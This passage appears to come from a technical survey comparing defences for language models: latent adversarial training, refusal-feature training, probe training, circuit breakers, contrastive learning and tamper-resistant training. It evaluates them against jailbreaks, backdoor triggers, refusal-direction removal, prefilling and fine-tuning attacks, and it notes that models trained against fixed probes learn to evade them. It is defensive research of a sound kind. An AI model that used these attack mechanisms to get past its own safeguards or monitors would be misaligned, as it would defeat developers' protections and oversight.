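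Still, this is evidence of transfer from activations to inputs, because the model became harder to jailbreak even though the training never searched for jailbreak prompts. R2D2, a defence that searches for adversarial prompts during training, used about 36 times as many GPU hours on Llama-2 and was less robust on average.

### Backdoors

A backdoor poses a different problem because the developer doesn't know the trigger. Training on ordinary prompts may never activate the bad behaviour, in which case it can't remove it. Perturbing the activations might produce the behaviour without the trigger.

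Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models from a public competition, each of which answered harmful requests helpfully when a secret trigger was present. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two responses, here the harmless one. They then repeated the training with targeted LAT, whose perturbations pushed the model to prefer the harmful response. Neither version used the real trigger. Afterwards, they added the trigger to prompts and scored the answers with a reward model that rates safer answers higher.

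DPO alone did little for most of the five models and made one backdoor stronger. DPO with LAT improved the scores of all five. In one model, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. MMLU accuracy was about one percentage point lower after DPO with LAT than after DPO alone.

DPO with LAT did not completely remove every backdoor. The model whose backdoor was hardest to remove had a safety score of 3.9 on ordinary prompts, but 0.0 when the trigger was present. That was still much better than its score of −4.3 with the trigger after DPO alone.

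The developer also had to know roughly what the backdoor did, since the perturbations were chosen to elicit harmful compliance. Casper and colleagues had assumed no such knowledge. They planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each with a keyword as the trigger and a nonsense string as the response, then trained on clean data with untargeted LAT. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding-level training on one dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, LAT, embedding-level training and random perturbations made the backdoors more entrenched. The evidence that robustness from LAT transfers to poisoned data is much stronger when the developer can guess the planted behaviour.

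### Relearning

In the third test, on unlearning, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books, with and without LAT, and then tried to recover the knowledge through prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's familiarity with the books under jailbreak prompts was 0.066 without LAT and 0.034 with it. When the prompt contained summaries of the books, the scores were 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it. The original model had scored 0.463 under jailbreak prompts and 0.575 with summaries, so unlearning without LAT had again achieved most of the reduction.

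They then tested LAT against a weight attack. They made Zephyr-7B, another open model, unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, using two methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to give low probability to the text it should forget. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them on other text. For each method they also trained a version with LAT, then attacked all the models by fine-tuning them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material.

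On average, the models without LAT recovered 74.7% of the accuracy they had lost, while those with LAT recovered 59.9%. So LAT slowed relearning, but two examples still restored more than half of the lost accuracy. For RMU, the difference could easily be chance. After relearning, RMU models scored 50.3% on WMDP-Bio without LAT and 43.0% with it, with standard errors over three runs of 5.8 and 7.4 percentage points.

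Che and colleagues later compared RMU with and without LAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no such advantage. Their strongest tampering attack raised the WMDP-Bio score from 26% to 57% for RMU and from 32% to 64% for RMU with LAT. The table converts these figures to the measure Sheshadri and colleagues used, which is the share of lost accuracy that the attack recovers.

| Study and model | Unlearning method | Score before unlearning | After unlearning | After the attack | Share recovered |
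|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | Gradient ascent with LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| Che and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | RMU | 70% | 26% | 57% | 70% |
| Che and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | RMU with LAT | 70% | 32% | 64% | 84% |

The effect of LAT on relearning looks different depending on whether we compare the models' gains or their final scores. In the Zephyr experiment, the model with LAT gained slightly more during relearning than the one without it (28.5 against 25.6 percentage points), but ended lower because it had unlearned more to begin with. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the gains were almost equal, at 31 and 32 points, but the model with LAT ended higher because it had unlearned less.

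That lower starting point partly reflects how Che and colleagues chose their models. They saved eight versions of each model during unlearning and reported the one with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. For RMU with LAT, the chosen version had kept more biology knowledge. A different choice could have changed the gap between the methods. Each reported score also comes from a single model, so the results don't show how much scores would vary across repeated runs.

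The attacks also differed greatly in strength. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned on two examples, whereas Che and colleagues used at least 64 in every fine-tuning attack and reported the most successful of several attacks. A defence that only slows relearning would look useful against the weaker attack but not the stronger ones. The different base models and LAT's sensitivity to its settings may also matter. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the different results, because three researchers worked on both papers.

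Most plausibly, LAT can delay relearning under a very small attack but does not reliably reduce what a determined attacker eventually recovers. Attackers can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing, which is a different test from recovering unlearned knowledge.

### Deleting the refusal direction

LAT trains on activation attacks, so it might do best against them. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested this by deleting the refusal direction from three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth of its 32 layers. They estimated each model's refusal direction from the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests, removed that direction at every layer, and then sent the model 520 harmful requests.

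The LAT model refused 16.9% of the requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the model with embedding-level training. Embedding-level training gave visible protection against this attack, but LAT did not. We can't conclude that LAT made the attack easier, because the 95% confidence intervals for the LAT model and the original overlap.

To find out why, Abbas and colleagues examined how harmful requests differed from harmless ones inside each model. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The top two directions explained 54% and 20% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 49% and 5% in the original and 44% and 5% in the model with embedding-level training. LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over many.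 They suggest that a single vector therefore captures refusal more precisely and makes a better target.

The toy model suggests a similar mechanism, in which training that pushes harmful requests further along one direction protects against small shifts but not against deleting that direction. This explanation is incomplete, because LAT's largest component was only five percentage points bigger than the original's. Most of the extra concentration was in the second component, which might have been expected to preserve some refusals after the attacker deleted a single direction.

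A refusal direction taken from one model also worked against others. When Abbas and colleagues attacked the LAT model with the original model's direction, it refused 25.8% of requests, more than when they used its own. The LAT model's direction was the most damaging in every case, cutting the refusal rate to 10.8% for the original model and 13.7% for the model with embedding-level training. The 38.1% refusal rate of the embedding-level model under its own direction therefore overstates its security, because an attacker can use another model's direction.

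All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, with LAT at one layer and one kind of activation attack. The confidence intervals account for variation between requests but not between training runs. Targeted LAT at several layers might behave differently, and a second study has tested this.

### Refusal feature adversarial training

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT, a method that deletes the refusal direction during training. The method is based on evidence that different jailbreaks have a similar effect inside a model. The researchers ran four kinds of jailbreak on three models and measured how each shifted the activations of harmful requests. All four shifts pointed largely against the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations along that direction to their usual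 value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This directly supports the idea that many inputs lead to the same internal state.

ReFAT does not search for a new perturbation at every step as LAT does. It estimates the refusal direction from small samples of harmful and harmless requests, then deletes it from the activations of some harmful requests while training the model to refuse them anyway. If *p* is the probability of deletion, the training minimises

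−*p* log *P*(refusal | direction deleted) − (1 − *p*) log *P*(refusal | activations unchanged) − log *P*(helpful answer | harmless request)

averaged over the training examples. The weights keep changing, so the program recomputes the direction every four steps. Nothing is deleted when the finished model runs.

The method uses the refusal direction as an easily computed approximation of the worst perturbation. In the toy model the two are the same, because the worst δ points directly against *w*. For real models, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that it was close to the most damaging in the last few layers. This test is fairly weak, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions seldom does much harm, and an optimised one could be more damaging than all 99.

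The next table shows their attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released, so it had targeted training at several layers.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal-direction removal | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 7.24 |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 6.85 |
| Embedding perturbations | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 6.94 |
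| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 6.54 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 |

LAT again protected less against refusal-direction removal than training on perturbed embeddings did, this time with a newer model and the targeted version of LAT. It still gave a little protection, reducing the attack's success by 8 points compared with the original model.

ReFAT's 10.4% is its result against the attack it trained on. The evidence of transfer is in the GCG and PAIR columns, where success rates fell by about 14 and 18 points although ReFAT never trained on an adversarial prompt. Ordinary refusal training on the same data barely changed those rates, so the drop came from the deletions. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, refusal training accounted for most of the improvement, but their version also trained the model away from harmful answers.

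The results were similar on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 63.5% to 16.6%, and that of refusal-direction removal fell from 85.6% to 21.1%. On Gemma-7B, the rates fell from 61.4% to 11.6% and from 92.8% to 18.8%, respectively. ReFAT also needed about a tenth as much computation as LAT. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce the computation LAT itself needs by not updating all of the model's parameters.

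Some of the GCG prompts that still beat ReFAT made the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues think the sample requests they used to find the refusal direction were too uniform to cover such cases, and recommend a more varied set.

A defense may also need to cover more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, unclear requests and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Many of these directions differed substantially. Deleting the one for safety largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the unclear or unsupported ones. Deleting a direction computed from all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly. A model that has learned to refuse without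 its main safety direction must be relying on something else, so a stronger test of ReFAT would look for that and delete it too.

### Training against probes

LAT and ReFAT perturb the activations but still evaluate the model by its output. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) evaluates the activations themselves using probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, in this case whether the text is harmful.

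At each step the model writes answers, and the probes score the activations at every token. If *z*ₖ(*h*) is the score from probe *k*, with positive values meaning harmful, the loss for a token with activations *h* is

sum over *k* of max(0, 1 + *z*ₖ(*h*))

This term is zero once every probe's score is −1 or lower. Another term keeps the model close to the original on ordinary requests.

If the probes stay fixed, the model learns to evade them. The loss fell to zero while the average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40. Harmful and harmless activations had both shifted across the probes' fixed boundary, so the probes classified harmful text as safe. Updating the probes after every step prevented this and made the model's answers less harmful. A newly trained probe could still tell harmful from harmless text about as well as before, so developers could still monitor the model.

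The researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the resulting model against 16 continuously updated probes. The table compares StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests (lower is safer).

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Starting model, refusal direction removed | After training against probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
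| GCG | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Prefilling | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Refusal-direction removal | 0.76 | — | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless conversations | 0.12 | — | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning on data that is 20% harmful | 0.86 | — | 0.66 |

The direct-request score of the probe-trained model varied between 0.05 and 0.13 across the paper's tests, so small differences mean little. The protection against prefilling is large, and the model gained it without training on adversarial prompts. However, neither GCG nor prefilling was adapted to the defence. The paper warns that these tests cannot show that the defence is secure, because earlier attackers who optimised against defences of this kind got past them.

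The result for refusal-direction removal needs similar caution. The probe-trained model explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. It usually reinterpreted the request as something innocent, gave an answer with no usable content or produced broken text. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, it gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The attack searches for the deletion that leaves the fewest refusals, and this criterion works poorly on a model that almost never refuses. An adaptive attacker would instead look for whatever makes the model change the subject. The resistance also depended on the training schedule. When the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at each step, three of the four resulting models became noticeably more harmful after the attack.

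Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations undid the defence. Afterwards, the probe-trained model scored 0.83, at least as high as the model it had started from, while the original Llama stayed at 0.12. A customer could therefore remove the protection by accident. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that their training had added a small update to a model still inclined to comply, and that further training overrode that update.

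Neither model remained robust when the data included harmful conversations. The probe-trained model scored between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the proportion of harmful conversations, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the original. This is a modest advantage over ordinary safety training, and it applies only when the attacker uses harmful data, since harmless data works better against this defence.

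## Defences against jailbreak prompts when activations or weights are attacked

Representation rerouting, the best-known defence against jailbreaks, changes a model's activations directly, as training against probes does. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced rerouting as a way to stop attacks the developer has not seen.

Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training teaches a model to turn harmful requests away but leaves intact the internal states in which it would write the answer, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. Their hope, like the one behind LAT, is that many attacks lead to the same internal states, in this case the ones in which the model writes harmful text. Scrambling those states should then work against all such attacks, including attacks on activations. The argument is weaker for weight attacks,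 because further training can undo the scrambling.

### Representation rerouting

Training uses two sets of examples. The first contains only harmful answers. Zou and colleagues delete the requests that prompted them, because including the requests might put a model that already refuses them into a refusing state. The second set contains text on which the model should not change: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, some refusals.

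At each step, the program runs the original model and the model in training on the same text. Call their activations *h* and *h*′. On harmful text the loss is

max(0, *h*·*h*′ / (|*h*| |*h*′|))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If *h* = (3, 4) and *h*′ = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If *h*′ = (4, −3), the vectors are at right angles and the loss is zero. Turning *h*′ further would make the cosine negative, but the maximum with zero keeps the loss from falling any lower.

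On the other texts the loss is |*h* − *h*′|, the distance between old and new activations. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

α(1 − *t*/2*T*) × harmful-text loss + α(*t*/2*T*) × other-text loss

where α is a constant. Training therefore begins with rerouting alone and ends with the two losses weighted equally. RMU, the unlearning method, is a close relative, but it pushes activations towards a large random vector whose size needs careful tuning.

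The finished model runs without a separate monitoring program. When it begins a harmful answer, its later layers receive activations unlike those they would normally continue from, and the text usually becomes incoherent.

The table shows attack success rates in Zou and colleagues' own tests. They did not train on any of these attacks, but they used some stored attack prompts to choose the method's settings.

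| Attack | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimised embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Shifted inner activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |

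With circuit breakers, the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama-3 fell by 71 percentage points, compared with 82 for prefilling attacks, so on these figures robustness transferred almost fully to activations. The MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. On Mistral, R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts, did better than circuit breakers against GCG, which succeeded 7.8% of the time. But PAIR still succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time, and embedding attacks 46.3%.

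### Contrastive representation learning

Rerouting moves harmful activations away from where they were without specifying where they should go. They could end up among the activations for harmless text. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, address this with a method known as CRL, which pulls similar examples together and pushes different ones apart. On harmful text its loss is

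max(0, *d*(*h*′, *p*) − *d*(*h*′, *h*) + *m*)

Here *d* is a distance, *p* is the average of the new activations for the harmful texts in the current batch, and *m* is a margin. The loss is zero when *h*′ is closer to *p* than to its old position *h* by at least *m*. Suppose *h* = (4, 0), *p* = (0, 3) and *m* = 3. At *h*′ = (1, 2), the distances to *p* and *h* are 1.4 and 3.6, so the loss is 0.8. At *h*′ = (0, 3), the distances are 0 and 5, so the loss is zero.

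For harmless text, the new activations should instead be closer to their old positions than to *p*. A third term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text close to their original values. Simko and colleagues prove that the circuit-breaker loss is a special case of their loss, without the parts that group harmful activations together and separate them from harmless ones.

Simko and colleagues also change where the harmful activations come from. They insert a small attack network at a randomly chosen layer, train it to make the model produce harmful answers, and use the resulting activations in CRL training. This resembles LAT, and it means that CRL's success against embedding attacks comes partly from training on that attack surface. On Llama 3 8B, they report that CRL lowers the success rate of embedding attacks from 29% with earlier defences of this type to 5%, and that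 of a strong variant of GCG from 14% to zero.

### Stronger attacks on the embeddings

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) showed that circuit breakers are less robust to embedding attacks than first reported. Schwinn and Geisler doubted the original result because, in other fields, an attacker who can change a continuous input without limit nearly always succeeds. They tested the two models that Zou and colleagues had released. Changing the optimiser and choosing a more sensible starting point for the embedding search raised the attack success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral. When they also generated several answers during each attack, the rate reached 100% on both models.

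The same attack succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. Measured this way, the defence gave no protection at all.

The last jump is partly due to how success was counted. Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 answers per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. This is a fair test of a downloaded model, whose owner can generate as many answers as they like, but it can't show whether circuit breakers made each attempt less likely to work. The 51.7% and 57.2% are better evidence on that question, and they already rule out most of the protection originally reported.

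A success rate also doesn't show how useful the answers were. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample and found that the automated judge had, if anything, missed some successes. But Simko and colleagues note that when one strong prompt attack gets past circuit breakers, the answers often degenerate into stuttering and are mostly unusable. StrongREJECT scores for both sets of answers would help show how much of the defence survived.

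Schwinn and Geisler recommend unlimited embedding attacks as a sanity check even for hosted models, whose customers can't carry them out.

### AnchorRep

Newer defences still have trouble with attacks on embeddings. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tried to stop jailbreaks that an attacker develops on one model and uses on another. They thought such prompts transfer because models represent harmful requests in similar ways, so they trained the defended model to represent those requests differently from a second, frozen model, the anchor.

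AnchorRep measures the similarity between two models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, CKA tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts, then compares the two tables. A value of 1 means that the models arrange the prompts in the same way, and 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated. AnchorRep lowers CKA on harmful prompts, while other losses move harmful activations towards the refusal direction and preserve harmless behaviour. It trains on only 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks.

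Wertheizer and colleagues tested five defended models against 2,000 jailbreaks, most of them developed on other models. The success rate was at most 1.1% on each model. On Mistral, it had been 36% before the defence was applied. They then let attackers optimise directly against the defended models. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Attack on the defended model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen-1.5-14B | Phi-3-medium-14B |
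|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 | −36 | −32 | −32 | −12 |
| PAIR | −50 | −10 | −14 | −2 | −10 |
| Optimised embeddings | −28 | −42 | −6 | −4 | −8 |

Robustness transferred to embedding attacks, but unevenly. The embedding attack's success rate fell even more than GCG's on Mistral, but only an eighth as much as GCG's on Qwen. Embedding attacks still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models. Model size can't fully explain the unevenness, since Vicuna has 7 billion parameters and gained only six points of robustness.

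The evidence that AnchorRep works by separating the models' representations is mixed. Within a family of models, pairs with higher CKA shared more jailbreaks (rank correlation 0.91), but between families the correlation was −0.34. When the researchers removed the CKA term from training on Mistral, transferred jailbreaks failed just as completely, but refusals on an over-refusal test rose by 32 points. In that experiment, the other losses were enough to stop the attacks, and the CKA term seems to have preserved usefulness.

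A defended model often answered a harmful request with fluent text that had no usable content, such as a description of an invented device. The researchers call this "hollow compliance" and did not count it as a successful attack. It resembles the probe-trained model's response about chicken fajitas. An attacker who searched specifically for usable answers might succeed more often than these figures indicate.

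Wertheizer and colleagues also measured how often each defence garbled answers on the over-refusal test, which uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On Llama-3, circuit breakers garbled 77% of answers and CRL garbled 28%. On Mistral, the figures were 22% and 34%. AnchorRep garbled none on either model. Ordinary conversation tests can miss this damage because few of their prompts trigger the defence. Some of the apparent robustness of circuit breakers therefore comes from the model garbling answers too readily.

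### Fine-tuning the hardened models

Hossain and colleagues tested jailbreak defences against attackers who change the model's weights. Their benchmark, TamperBench, covers 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardened with ReFAT, circuit breakers, CRL and LAT. Using the published weights avoids the risk of testing a poor reimplementation of a defence.

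One of the nine attacks optimises embeddings, and the other eight fine-tune the model. Two of those eight use harmless data, to represent a customer who accidentally weakens the safeguards. Three use harmful conversations, translated into French in one case. The last three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which wraps harmful training examples in a jailbreak prompt. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that prompts which work better as jailbreaks generally also make jailbreak-tuning more effective.

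The outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on choices such as how long to train, so the benchmark tries 40 combinations of settings for each model and fine-tuning attack, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. It discards any combination that lowers the MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth, then keeps the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. A model's worst case is its highest StrongREJECT score across all the attacks.

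| StrongREJECT score | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CRL |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average over malicious attacks | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| After harmless fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The average uses a smaller automated judge than the worst case does, so the two rows are not directly comparable, but the models can be compared fairly within each row. CRL gave almost no protection in the worst case and a little on average. Its clearest benefit was against accidental damage.

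The other jailbreak defences did no better at preserving refusals. After malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3 refused about 10% of harmful requests, and the models with ReFAT, circuit breakers, CRL and LAT refused between 9% and 13%. ReFAT had protected well against refusal-direction removal, but after fine-tuning the ReFAT model refused about as rarely as the undefended one. The worst case exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models.

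### The attack search and the utility limit

The worst case assumes an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds. Eight fine-tuning attacks with 40 trials each produce 320 altered versions of a model, and the attacker needs only one that works. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying in this way, so the worst case is the right test of whether a defence prevents a successful attack. It doesn't measure whether the defence made the attacker work harder, because a model that failed on the first trial would have the same worst case as one that failed only on the fortieth.

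Hossain and colleagues rated CRL more highly in an earlier version of the benchmark, where they called it Triplet and described it as "a leading alignment-stage defense". Its average score after malicious attacks was 0.52, compared with 0.77 for the undefended model. It refused 38% of requests, while the undefended model refused 15%. However, their worst-case scores already differed by only 0.01.

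The later version used more harmful examples, allowed longer training and stopped hiding the harmful material among harmless data in the jailbreak-tuning attacks. The gap in average scores shrank from 0.25 to 0.06, most likely because the attacks were stronger, although other details of the benchmark also changed. CRL seems to resist limited or disguised fine-tuning attacks, which a customer of a fine-tuning service might try, but not attacks by someone who has the weights and doesn't need to disguise the attack.

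In the later version, the researchers also searched for the best settings for every fine-tuning attack but used fixed settings for the embedding attack, because each run took seven or eight times as much compute. The embedding attack did comparatively little harm to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the earlier version. This isn't good evidence that embeddings are the safer surface, because a better search greatly changed Schwinn and Geisler's results.

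The limit on lost utility excludes models that the attack has ruined, such as a fine-tuned variant of the ReFAT model that scored zero on MMLU-Pro in the earlier version. But the limit can also make a defence look stronger than it is, if the defence fails only when the attacker accepts a larger loss. When the researchers allowed a loss of 20% instead of 10%, CRL was among the models whose harmfulness rose most. An attacker who wants a few answers about one subject may not care about a lower score on a broad exam, so the 10% limit suits only some attackers.

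The limit on the drop in utility is also hard to apply precisely. The earlier version measured utility on 140 questions, so a score of 44% has a standard error of about four percentage points, roughly the drop the limit permits. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but some trials may still have been counted or excluded by chance.

### Shallow alignment

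*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common cause for a model's vulnerability to attacks through its prompts and its weights. It argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the model's answer. The model refuses when its answer begins with an apology, but little stops it from complying if an attacker gets it to begin in any other way.

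The first piece of evidence comes from models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma-7B, it dropped from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Models learn from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training can get good test results just by making those opening words more likely.

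To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models along the same harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over possible tokens of *P*(token) × log(*P*(token) / *Q*(token))

where *P* is the safety-trained model's probability and *Q* the base model's. Imagine only two possible tokens. If the trained model gives the refusing one a probability of 99% and the base model 20%, the divergence is about 1.54. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, it is only 0.02. In both Llama and Gemma the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

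How developers train models explains the pattern. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

This explanation fits prefilling attacks well. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. The explanation also fits attacks such as GCG, which search for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

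When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on harmful examples, the attack's success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The error and the gradients on those examples were largest at the first few tokens, so training changed the model's predictions for those tokens most. An attacker needs very little training if only the opening of an answer has to change.

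If shallow alignment is the common cause, deeper alignment should help on both attack surfaces. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmful and then turn into a refusal. Its probabilities at later tokens moved further from the base model's, and it became more robust to prefilling, adversarial suffixes and attacks that vary how the model samples tokens.

The paper's second defence, for fine-tuning, is a training objective that penalises large changes to the probabilities of the first tokens. It made the safety training more persistent, which supports the paper's account. But the defence works only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses that objective, so it can't protect weights that an attacker has downloaded.

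*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) argues that most safety training still depends on the first few tokens of an answer, and that protection should instead work through the model's internal representations throughout the answer. Circuit breakers already come close to this. They act on harmful text itself, with no request or refusal before it, and in Zou and colleagues' tests they cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. They therefore meet Qi and colleagues' standard for deep alignment, which is that a model can recover from a harmful start. But in TamperBench, the circuit-breaker model refused about as rarely after fine-tuning as the undefended one. This kind of depth protects against prompts but not against changes to the weights, so shallow alignment can explain at most part of why fine-tuning attacks work.

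Fine-tuning attacks also differ in which parts of a refusal they damage. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, divided refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting to refuse and completing the refusal. They compared fine-tuning on openly harmful examples with fine-tuning that gives the model a new, always obedient identity. Both disrupted the last two stages, though in different ways and to different degrees. Only the openly harmful examples did much damage to recognition. A defence that protects the opening tokens could therefore leave a model exposed to an attack that stops it from noticing the harm.

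### Harmless fine-tuning and later jailbreaks

Changing a model's weights can weaken its protection against harmful prompts even when nobody intends an attack. Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, and they suspect that shallow alignment contributes to this. In TamperBench, training on harmless passages from books tended to make models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability.

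Among defences against jailbreaks, CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, whereas training against probes made it far worse. The two experiments used different data, so we can compare only the direction of the effects.

These scores come from plain harmful requests, so they measure how many refusals the fine-tuning removed, but not how much easier it became to jailbreak the model on requests it still refuses. Measuring that would require running the same jailbreak attacks on both the hardened and the undefended model, before and after harmless fine-tuning. Until someone does this, a customer who fine-tunes the model can't assume that the developer's jailbreak results still hold.

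## Defences against fine-tuning when prompts or activations are attacked

Making a model hard to jailbreak does little to stop people from fine-tuning its refusals away. Other defences train the model to withstand fine-tuning, and their developers mostly test them against fine-tuning. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can also delete the refusal direction or write the first words of the model's answer, and both take much less compute than training.

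### Simulating the attacker

TAR is the best-known defence of this kind. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and train it against simulated attacks. Each step has three stages:

1. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps.
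2. At several points along the way, it measures how unsafe the copy has become and works out which change to the weights would make it safer.
3. It applies those changes to the original model, along with a change that preserves ordinary abilities, and discards the copy.

In symbols, the training looks for

min over θ of [λ × average over attacks of safety loss(attack(θ)) + retain loss(θ)]

where θ stands for the weights and λ sets how much tamper resistance matters. The retain loss rises when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or when its activations on that text drift.

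Measuring safety after the attack changes which models seem safer. Suppose one model predicts hazardous text very badly, with a loss of 8, but fine-tuning lowers the loss to 1. Another has a loss of 5 both before and after the same fine-tuning. The first model would score better on the objective used in ordinary unlearning, while the second scores better on TAR's.

Calculating how a change in the model's weights θ alters all 64 steps of an attack would take a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to θ, so it applies whatever change would help the attacked copy directly to θ.

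The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply tried to keep the attacker's loss high, the model learned to make it very large for the first few steps and let it fall afterwards. Maximising the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text, which is highest when every token is equally likely, kept the attacker's loss high throughout. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, which rewards the attacked copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

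On WMDP-Bio, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% and the TAR model scored 28.1%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's average score was 35.2%, whereas a model unlearned with RMU went back up to 64.9%. But TAR cut MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. With λ at a quarter of its final value, MMLU accuracy was 62.5% and the WMDP-Bio score after attack was 39.9%, so a developer can keep more general accuracy by accepting less resistance to fine-tuning.

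TAR's robustness depends on which attacks the training simulates. An attack that combined a phase of harmless training with a phase of harmful training raised the WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a version of this attack to the simulated attacks, the score after the attack was 29.7%. TAR's robustness also varied when the attacker trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

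TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the undefended one. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

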